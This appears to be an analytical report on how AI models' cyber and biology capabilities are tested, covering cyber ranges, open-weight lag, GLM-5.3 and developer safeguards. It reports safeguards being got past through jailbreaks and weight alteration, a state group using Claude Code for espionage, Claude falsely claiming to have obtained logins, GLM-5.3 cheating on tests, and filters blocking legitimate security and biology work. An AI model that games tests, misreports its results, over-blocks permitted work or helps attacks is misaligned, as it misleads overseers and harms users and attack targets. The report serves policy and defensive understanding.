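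The sceptics' comparison had a factual basis, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The second version, which Anthropic released to its partners, was much stronger. Many of the tests that people first used to compare the models were also too easy to reveal a difference between them.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Publicly recorded serious flaws across 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, after Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased,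 although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The lead maintainer of curl, whose team had reportedly already used several AI tools, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was any better at finding problems than those tools.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That may still matter a good deal, because people have to check every report. A clearer test of discovery would be to give an old and a new model the same code and budget.

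### GPT-6 Astra against real targets

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes close to such a comparison because it reports how Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did on the same tests. The company's main test, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges involving current software and hardware. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't know in advance how an attack would work, so a model may have to discover a zero-day to succeed. Astra solved 86 of the challenges and Sol solved 34.

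| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

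Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. People may find a task hard because it is long or tedious, which may not make it hard for a model. It is therefore risky to infer what a model can do next from the difficulty of the tasks it has already completed.

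Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in the latest release of a widely used database system, would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another, in a browser, was less serious because Irregular had switched off a protection that an attacker would normally also have to defeat. A third let a phone app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Irregular reported the flaws to the parties responsible.

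Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that different developers' scores on CyScenarioBench are comparable. Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29.2 per cent and its successor, Mythos 5, at 36.7 per cent, both well below Astra's 59 per cent.

Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while OpenAI reported some success against hardened software, including the browser attack that took Astra more than a day. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The two findings need not conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the testers may have chosen targets of different difficulty. OpenAI also gave Astra unusually generous resources in the browser test.

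Public versions of such models may show much less ability because they refuse some requests. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, five of seven closed models refused every request that the researchers classed as risky. The three open-weight models rarely refused and succeeded on 59 to 64 per cent of the risky tasks that the researchers could check, the highest rates in the study. An attacker might therefore get more help from a less capable model that rarely refuses.

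### How a cyber range works

A model that writes excellent exploits may still fail to take over an organisation's network, because it has to move between many machines. The AI Security Institute tests this ability with cyber ranges, which are networks of virtual computers connected like those of a company. It gives an AI agent access to one machine on the network, a set of tools and a goal. The agent enters commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Information it finds on one machine, such as a password, may let it into another.

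The institute's first corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. It planted a route through the network, so it knows the order of the steps and can count how many an agent completes. Counting steps was essential while no model could finish, because pass-or-fail scoring would have given every model a zero.

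In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. Its seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The average also counts easy and hard steps equally, and it does not show whether the failed runs all stopped at the same obstacle.

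Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit, so the institute expected it to do better with more tokens.

Its other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and failed to complete the range, so the result showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May a newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. The Decoder reports that no other model had completed Cooling Tower.

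Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-defended company. They had no defenders, lacked many common security tools, and imposed no penalty on an agent for actions likely to set off an alarm. The institute warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

### Zero Energy

The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for its offices, network administrators and researchers. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and software on the machines monitors for attacks.

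The agent started without a login and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. It received no hints, and nobody had planted a route through the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run. The times and costs below come from the technical report, as summarised in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

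| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs solved** | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| **Median time per solve** | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| **Median cost per solve** | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used the five-hour figure, but the median run took almost three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also objects to comparing the five hours with the five months spent building the range, because the time needed to build a test doesn't show how long human attackers would need to pass it.

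Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability in this particular network. By the same calculation that testers use for repeated failures, a model with a success rate below about 78 per cent would succeed twelve times in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. The models' methods also surprised the institute. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done in the institute's earlier ranges.

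Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- **Disabled safeguards.** OpenAI's protections against cyber misuse were off, unlike in the public versions.
- **No human defenders.** Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the intrusion.
- **Missing protections.** The institute had switched off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it did not work well inside the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
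- **A router misconfiguration.** A mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. They still had no login, but they had in effect skipped the first stage of the attack.
- **A narrow goal.** The models only had to obtain one administrator's credentials. They didn't have to steal data, remain in the network or cause damage.

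The misconfiguration is the most serious problem with treating the result as a complete break-in. The result supports the narrower claim that the models can take over a hardened network once they have some access to its interior. In the next version, the institute plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

Both Astra models succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, a very large difference that none of these conditions easily explains. Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failure does not prove that it lacks the ability.

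Other features of the test could have made the task harder or led the institute to underestimate the models. The models had no internet access, and better tools, larger budgets or human guidance might have improved their results. The simulated company was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, so the models had less to search through but also fewer mistakes to exploit. The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

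### Live networks, human attackers and other costs

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and do not provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He considered it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks unaided. These judgements are compatible because many organisations have neither a hardened network nor a team monitoring it.

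Irregular's results suggest that defenders might make a large difference, because Astra was much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly any better at evading detection. Fifteen hours of experiments inside a network would also give a security team many chances to notice something unusual. But the models in Zero Energy had no reason to avoid detection, so their behaviour shows little about how well they could do it. Testing this requires ranges with active defenders, which the institute has said it intends to build.

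The tests also don't show how much a model helps a human attacker. Unlike the biology trials, the main cyber tests had the model work alone, and the institute did not measure how much it helped people in Zero Energy. Saebo and colleagues cite Anthropic as saying that engineers with no security background obtained working exploits from Mythos Preview overnight. This suggests that the model helps novices considerably, but there was no comparison group. Experts might benefit differently, by handing routine work to the model and running more attacks at once. A trial could give novices and experts the same cyber range, with and without a model, and record how far they got and how many hours they spent.

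The cost of solving Zero Energy covers only the model's computing. A real attacker would also need a model whose safeguards would not block the attack, a route into the victim's network, and a way to avoid or outpace the victim's security team. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute on these barriers but doubts that they would stop an attack. How much they matter depends on what limits the attacker. A model like Astra would greatly help criminals who can buy access to networks cheaply but struggle to move through them. It would help less if their main difficulty is collecting ransoms.

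One of Anthropic's benchmarks, SCONE-bench, puts a dollar value on successful attacks by testing whether models can steal from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Given eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulation from 12 contracts that real thieves had robbed in 2026, about $15 million more than the next best model. The simulation ends when the money leaves the contract, but a real thief would still have to spend it without being traced.

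## How much warning do the tests give?

A test result helps defenders most if it arrives well before attackers have the same ability. The warning time is the gap between the test that reveals an ability and attackers' first use of it. Suppose testers find in January that a new model can take over an office network, and criminals first use AI to do so in September. Network owners then have up to eight months to prepare, or up to six if the testers don't share the result until March.

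Attackers can end the warning period early by getting past the safeguards on the tested model. Otherwise they may wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, which they can run on their own machines without monitoring. Researchers rarely see either happen, so they estimate the warning time by measuring how quickly the best models improve and how far open-weight models lag behind them.

### The cyber time horizon

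The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks improvement with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a set reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains the method. AISI gives a model a set of narrow tasks, in each of which it must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The institute estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and it timed people doing over a third of them. It then uses the model's successes and failures to calculate the length of task at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

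For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. This is the time an expert would need, and the model may take more or less. Each model gets 2.5 million tokens per task, far below the 100 million that the institute allows on its cyber ranges. The low limit keeps results comparable from year to year, but it means they understate what models can do.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so the revision raises the implied annual growth from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9.

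| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in one year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Growth in two years | 8 times | 34 times |
| A 16-minute horizon after one year | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Time to grow from 16 minutes to 8 hours | 39 months | 23 months |

After the revision, someone who had expected models to handle a full day of expert work in a little over three years would expect it in under two. But the February estimate was internal. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the public figure, a doubling time of roughly eight months. Companies that relied on that figure were soon planning with a number the institute had replaced.

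Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the institute removed the token limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the institute could tell that the two models' horizons were long but couldn't measure them. It also couldn't tell whether the results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

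The estimates for the longest tasks are based on little data, since only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the institute has few human timings for those. The trend before Mythos Preview is more robust. Leaving out any one model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of about 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. METR's results for software tasks, a broader skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

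Using the trend to predict when a model will become useful to a criminal group is much harder, because nobody has established how long a horizon it would need and the tasks include no defenders. Progress has also outpaced the institute's own expectations. After both Astra models solved Zero Energy, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," according to Engadget.

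### How far open-weight models lag behind

An open-weight release permanently ends the warning period for whatever abilities the model has, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies and anyone with the weights can train away much of the model's tendency to refuse.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) calls the gap between closed and open models "preparation time" for defenders. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks and also ran them on its cyber ranges. It then matched each open model with the closed model whose results were most similar and counted the months between their release dates.

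| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | 32-step corporate range |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

From these results, the institute estimated that the leading open model was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. If the length of the tasks the best closed models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means open models can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long.

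The lag only approximates the warning time. The warning can be longer than the lag, because testers often see a closed model before its release and can alert others early, and because attackers need time to put a new open model to use. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so their true lag may be shorter than measured.

Open models can also be much cheaper. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task at its developer's advertised price and Opus cost $12.50. An attacker could make more than 40 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which would help wherever failed attempts go unnoticed.

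The institute warned that its measurements did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, but it had an answer within weeks.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company had trained it in controlled environments to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. It then released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports.

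Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and published the results on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits by itself, but that it came without meaningful safeguards. The figures below come from Kumari's (2026) *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

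| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits of browser flaws | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Anthropic's internal test: full control of a program | 4% | 6% |

Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Opus 4.6 had no successes on the internal test, and neither did three popular open-weight models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. So only one open-weight model in these comparisons had reached Mythos Preview's level, although attackers need only one such model.

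Anthropic also had researchers work with the model on isolated systems. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. This took a day of the model's time and less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash was given public information about two known flaws and built a working exploit from them in eight hours. That cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of human attention. The researchers were experts, so the sessions show that an exploit may now take little of an expert's time, but not that a novice could have got the same result.

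GLM-5.3 refused direct malicious requests, but Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Altering the model's weights cut its refusal rate from above 90 per cent to around 2 or 3 per cent on two of three sets of harmful requests, with little loss of general scientific ability. According to Kumari, several developers published altered versions within days of the launch.

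Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its findings on capability have independent support. CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released at that point, about four months behind the US frontier. That comparison included US models available only to vetted users, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular also saw the model succeed at multistage attacks, though the model got some correct answers by cheating.

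An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run something like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Tom's Hardware, however, points out that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. A desktop can't do this for now, but a criminal group with money to rent or buy the hardware probably could, so the warning time is longer for some attackers than for others.

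Help Net Security quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh as expecting open models with cyber abilities comparable to those of GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, during 2027. He bases this on a lag of four to six months. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, so a strict reading would put the first such open model between January and March. Haigh's looser date is sensible, because a handful of past comparisons is too few to predict the next lag to the month. An open developer might also withhold a model of that strength, as Z.ai briefly did.

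### Training a model for harm before its release

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to ask what attackers could modify it to do. OpenAI tried to find out before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model family, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model further to make it as capable as they could in biology and cyber security. This method is called malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model on biology tasks related to creating a threat, with access to web browsing, and on capture-the-flag challenges for cyber security.

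They then compared it with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields. The retrained model did worse than o3 overall, which helped persuade OpenAI to proceed with the release. But the margin was sometimes narrow. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated human expert score. The study concluded that the release could add somewhat to the biological abilities of open models.

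This is a much better test for an open-weight model than checking whether the original version refuses, because refusals are the first thing an attacker would remove. It still cannot establish a true worst case, because OpenAI could use only the training methods and tools of 2025, while attackers will have the weights indefinitely and can apply later inventions. The test may overstate the risk from small criminal groups, since few of them could train a model as well as OpenAI can. The reassurance also depends on o3 actually having been below the threshold, and on proxy tests that leave out the dangerous work.

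Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker before they test, using six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. In malicious fine-tuning, money and time largely determine the result. A finding that a model stays below a threshold after a week of training on rented computers would mean little if the threat model assumes an attacker with a year and a government's budget.

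### Anthropic's 2023 warning about biology

Forecasts of a model's dangers are more useful if earlier ones proved accurate, and one from July 2023 is old enough to check. After its first biology exercise, Anthropic warned that the risks might become real "in the next two to three years, rather than five or more", which meant between July 2025 and July 2026. The forecast was for models without mitigations.

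Models' knowledge has grown about as quickly as Anthropic feared. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent on the AI Security Institute's (AISI) biology questions, and AISI reports that the best models now far surpass that. It adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give, though models have also made considerable progress in writing protocols and solving laboratory problems. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, just before the forecast window opened. The safeguards are weak evidence that the forecast was right, because Anthropic had made the forecast itself and introduced them as a precaution.

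Evidence about what people can do with the models is mixed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in December 2025 that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no advantage for novices on its main measure, but it took place as Anthropic's window opened, so it did not test the models released during most of that period.

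No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, but this is almost no evidence against the warning. Righetti's central estimates imply a 99.7 per cent chance of two years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker if nobody has the AI system he describes, and 97.9 per cent if people do, even though the system multiplies the risk sevenfold. Anthropic and others also added safeguards in the meantime, so the condition in the forecast no longer held for the leading closed models.

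As models have improved, the tests have not become better at determining whether they are dangerous. Zhang recounts that by February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction, and expected that it might soon be impossible to rule out its next threshold. He also cites David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A warning based on a failure to rule out a danger may be prudent, but later events can hardly prove it wrong.

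### OpenAI's warning about cyber security

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models might reach the High level on its scale, and said it would plan and evaluate as though each new one could. This warning is easier to assess because cyber abilities are easier to test. OpenAI's models had improved on capture-the-flag challenges from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

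GPT-5.5 came out four months after the warning and completed the institute's 32-step corporate range in three of ten attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which later solved Zero Energy, followed in September, nine months after the warning. The warning was therefore right about the direction, and the results came quickly. Whether these attacks met OpenAI's definition of High depends partly on whether an unmonitored network counts as reasonably well defended.

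For defenders, the more useful comparison is with the date when anyone could download such abilities. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August 2026, more than eight months after OpenAI's warning but less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A company that acted on the trend in December had almost twice as long to prepare as one that waited for a model to demonstrate the ability. But it would have acted on weaker evidence, because capture-the-flag scores do not show whether a model can attack a whole network.

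In a broader forecast in 2025, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing techniques, and did not expect it to create new kinds of threat. It also thought that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open models. GLM-5.3 has put exploit-writing within reach of many groups besides those states. But writing an exploit is only one part of an advanced operation, and public evidence does not show how many groups can manage the rest.

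### What attackers have already done

The clearest early case of misuse came before OpenAI's warning. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign it had detected that September, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained login details that did not work.

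The December warning came after an attack of this kind had already happened. Sonnet 4.5, released in the month Anthropic detected the campaign, had a time horizon of only 16 minutes in the institute's deliberately limited test. But the attackers did not need a model that could work reliably for a day without help, because they could divide an intrusion into short tasks, check the results and restart whatever failed. A test of how far a model gets alone may therefore give warning months after a skilled team has started using models to do most of its work.

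Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work also does not measure uplift. A state group has its own hackers and might have broken into the same organisations without AI, only more slowly or with more staff. Measuring uplift would require knowing what the group would have done without AI, and Anthropic could see only how it used Claude. The campaign confirms that capable attackers want these tools and can get past a closed model's safeguards, but it does not show how much more damage they did as a result.

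Later incidents can be even harder to interpret. In December 2026, Engadget reported that an "AI-powered hack" had taken down some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days. To count this as confirmation of the NCSC's concerns, an analyst would need to know which model the attackers used and which steps they could not have done without it. Even a full account of one incident would not show whether AI had made attacks more common.

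In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe expects the larger change to come from private use of open models. He argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that agents able to help with many tasks could transform it. One person might direct a team of agents as they break into networks, stay there and spread. If he is right, tests for one decisive new ability, such as writing exploits for unknown flaws, may miss when ordinary crime becomes much cheaper to commit.

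Forecasts would also become harder to check against events. Anthropic found the espionage campaign because the attackers used its service, where it could examine their accounts. A group that runs GLM-5.3 on its own machines leaves no such record with the developer. As attackers move to open models, reported misuse could fall even while actual misuse rises.

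## What do developers change when a test finds a dangerous capability?

After a worrying test result, the developer has to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold and choose safeguards to match. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes the company's process. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders assesses the remaining risk and the strength of the safeguards, then advises OpenAI's leadership on whether to release the model. A board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may delay the release, limit who can use the model or switch off some of its features.

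### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so developers have to base their decisions on weaker evidence, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2025.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard, which was stricter than the protections on any of its earlier models. Opus 4 had done so much better in tests than its predecessor that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with a basic science background develop weapons, though the company had not established that the model had reached the threshold that requires ASL-3. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that acting early let the company refine the protections before it needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold.

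Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code, as High in biology. The evidence in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) was mixed. The agent got four of ten difficult literature-search questions right, while the older o3 averaged 1.5. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored below the expert baseline. Seven specialists spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse. They thought it could greatly help graduate students, but that less experienced users would still need practical skills. They also thought its errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

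OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It rated the agent High because its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and several improvements that each look minor can together put a model over it.

The argument for precaution is that a developer can remove an unnecessary filter later but cannot undo an attack that a missing filter allowed. This is a good argument for a temporary restriction, but these restrictions have tended to last. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology in September 2026, again as a precaution, because the model passed OpenAI's marks on three of four tests. OpenAI says laboratory trials might change this conclusion, but such trials take months, and the largest one so far used models from 2025. If each new model arrives before anyone has finished testing the last one in a laboratory, the precaution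 may never end.

### How the biology safeguards work

OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent assumed that an attacker would have to question the agent persistently for weeks or months, so the safeguards only have to make the attacker's project as a whole difficult. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections likewise do not try to withhold individual facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

Trained refusals are the simplest safeguard. OpenAI trains its public models to explain a virology experiment in general terms but withhold detailed steps and troubleshooting advice. This also deprives legitimate researchers of the details they need most. On difficult prompts from testers with PhDs, ChatGPT agent's training alone produced a safe answer 87.9 per cent of the time, leaving the rest to other safeguards.

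Developers can add filters that work outside the model. In ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether the answer was too dangerous to show. On a set of difficult examples, the second filter caught 83.8 per cent of the dangerous ones, but about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous cases. Filters also need computing power for every message they check, though Anthropic described the extra computing power its own filters need as moderate.

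Developers also monitor accounts and suspend people who repeatedly ask for dangerous help. OpenAI may report extreme cases to the police. Monitoring reduces users' privacy because a company has to keep conversations to find a pattern in them. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic keeps data from its newest models for 30 days for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some business customers, and is testing a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

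None of these measures would stop a thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and ran it elsewhere. For Opus 4, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte of weights would take nearly 12 days, which would give security staff time to notice. The burden falls mainly on the developer's own employees, who have to work within the same limits.

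Removing dangerous material from the training data affects the model more deeply. A jailbreak cannot unlock something the model never learned, and the protection would partly survive theft or an open-weight release. However, vaccine researchers may need the same material, and a model with web access might look it up. The developer also has to choose what to remove before training, without yet knowing what the model will be able to do. This measure is therefore more useful for the next model than for the one that has just failed a test.

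Anthropic used a related method in another field when it trained the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, limiting gains in some skills that could speed up AI research. The company says those skills stayed roughly level with an earlier model's and general coding ability did not decline. Separating dangerous biology from useful biology in this way would probably be harder, because the two share so much knowledge.

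### The burden on legitimate users

By the time Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters covered much more than weapons. They block most biology research tasks, as well as security work such as writing exploits. CSO reports that, according to Anthropic, an older model took over in fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions. The share was probably far higher for some professions. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that even his routine defensive tasks, such as responding to an intrusion, went to the older model. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests to AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

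Anthropic then relaxed the filters twice. The figures below are its own.

| Fewer blocks than in the previous version | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | About 60% | About 60% |
| Biology | 85%, including medical questions | About 40% |
| Overall | – | About 55% |

Part of the first reduction came from a rule change. Anthropic began letting Fable users search for software flaws, which defenders do constantly, but still barred them from developing exploits. The company says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks it removed were mistakes. A drop in blocks cannot confirm this, because a filter that let everything through would also block fewer requests. To check the claim, outsiders would need to know what share of dangerous requests each version catches.

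### GPT-6 Astra: four weeks from warning to release

The decision about GPT-6 Astra was faster because testers can measure cyber abilities directly. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

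OpenAI immediately paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access, encrypted weights, and monitoring whenever Astra worked as an agent, even during training. The company applied them before release because a model at this level could cause damage even with no outside customers, if someone stole it or if it acted beyond its instructions. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after an incident in July, and it held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

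On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating. The main evidence was Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, though Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets. One way to reach the threshold is to develop exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, so a company that wanted to avoid the label could have used the same evidence to argue for High. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but the case shows that a written threshold can leave a developer considerable discretion.

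OpenAI released Astra for broad use despite its Critical rating, two days after judging that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber security work. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests and monitored risky accounts more closely. For those accounts, Astra refuses most dual-use requests that it allows from other users. OpenAI also monitors activity across conversations, because an attacker can split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

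OpenAI admitted that these measures would inconvenience users more at launch than it wanted in the long run. They might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. It also called enforcement against whole accounts imprecise, since a defender who studies many flaws can look much like an attacker. For weeks, the delay also kept defenders from using Astra to find flaws in their own systems.

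### Trusted access

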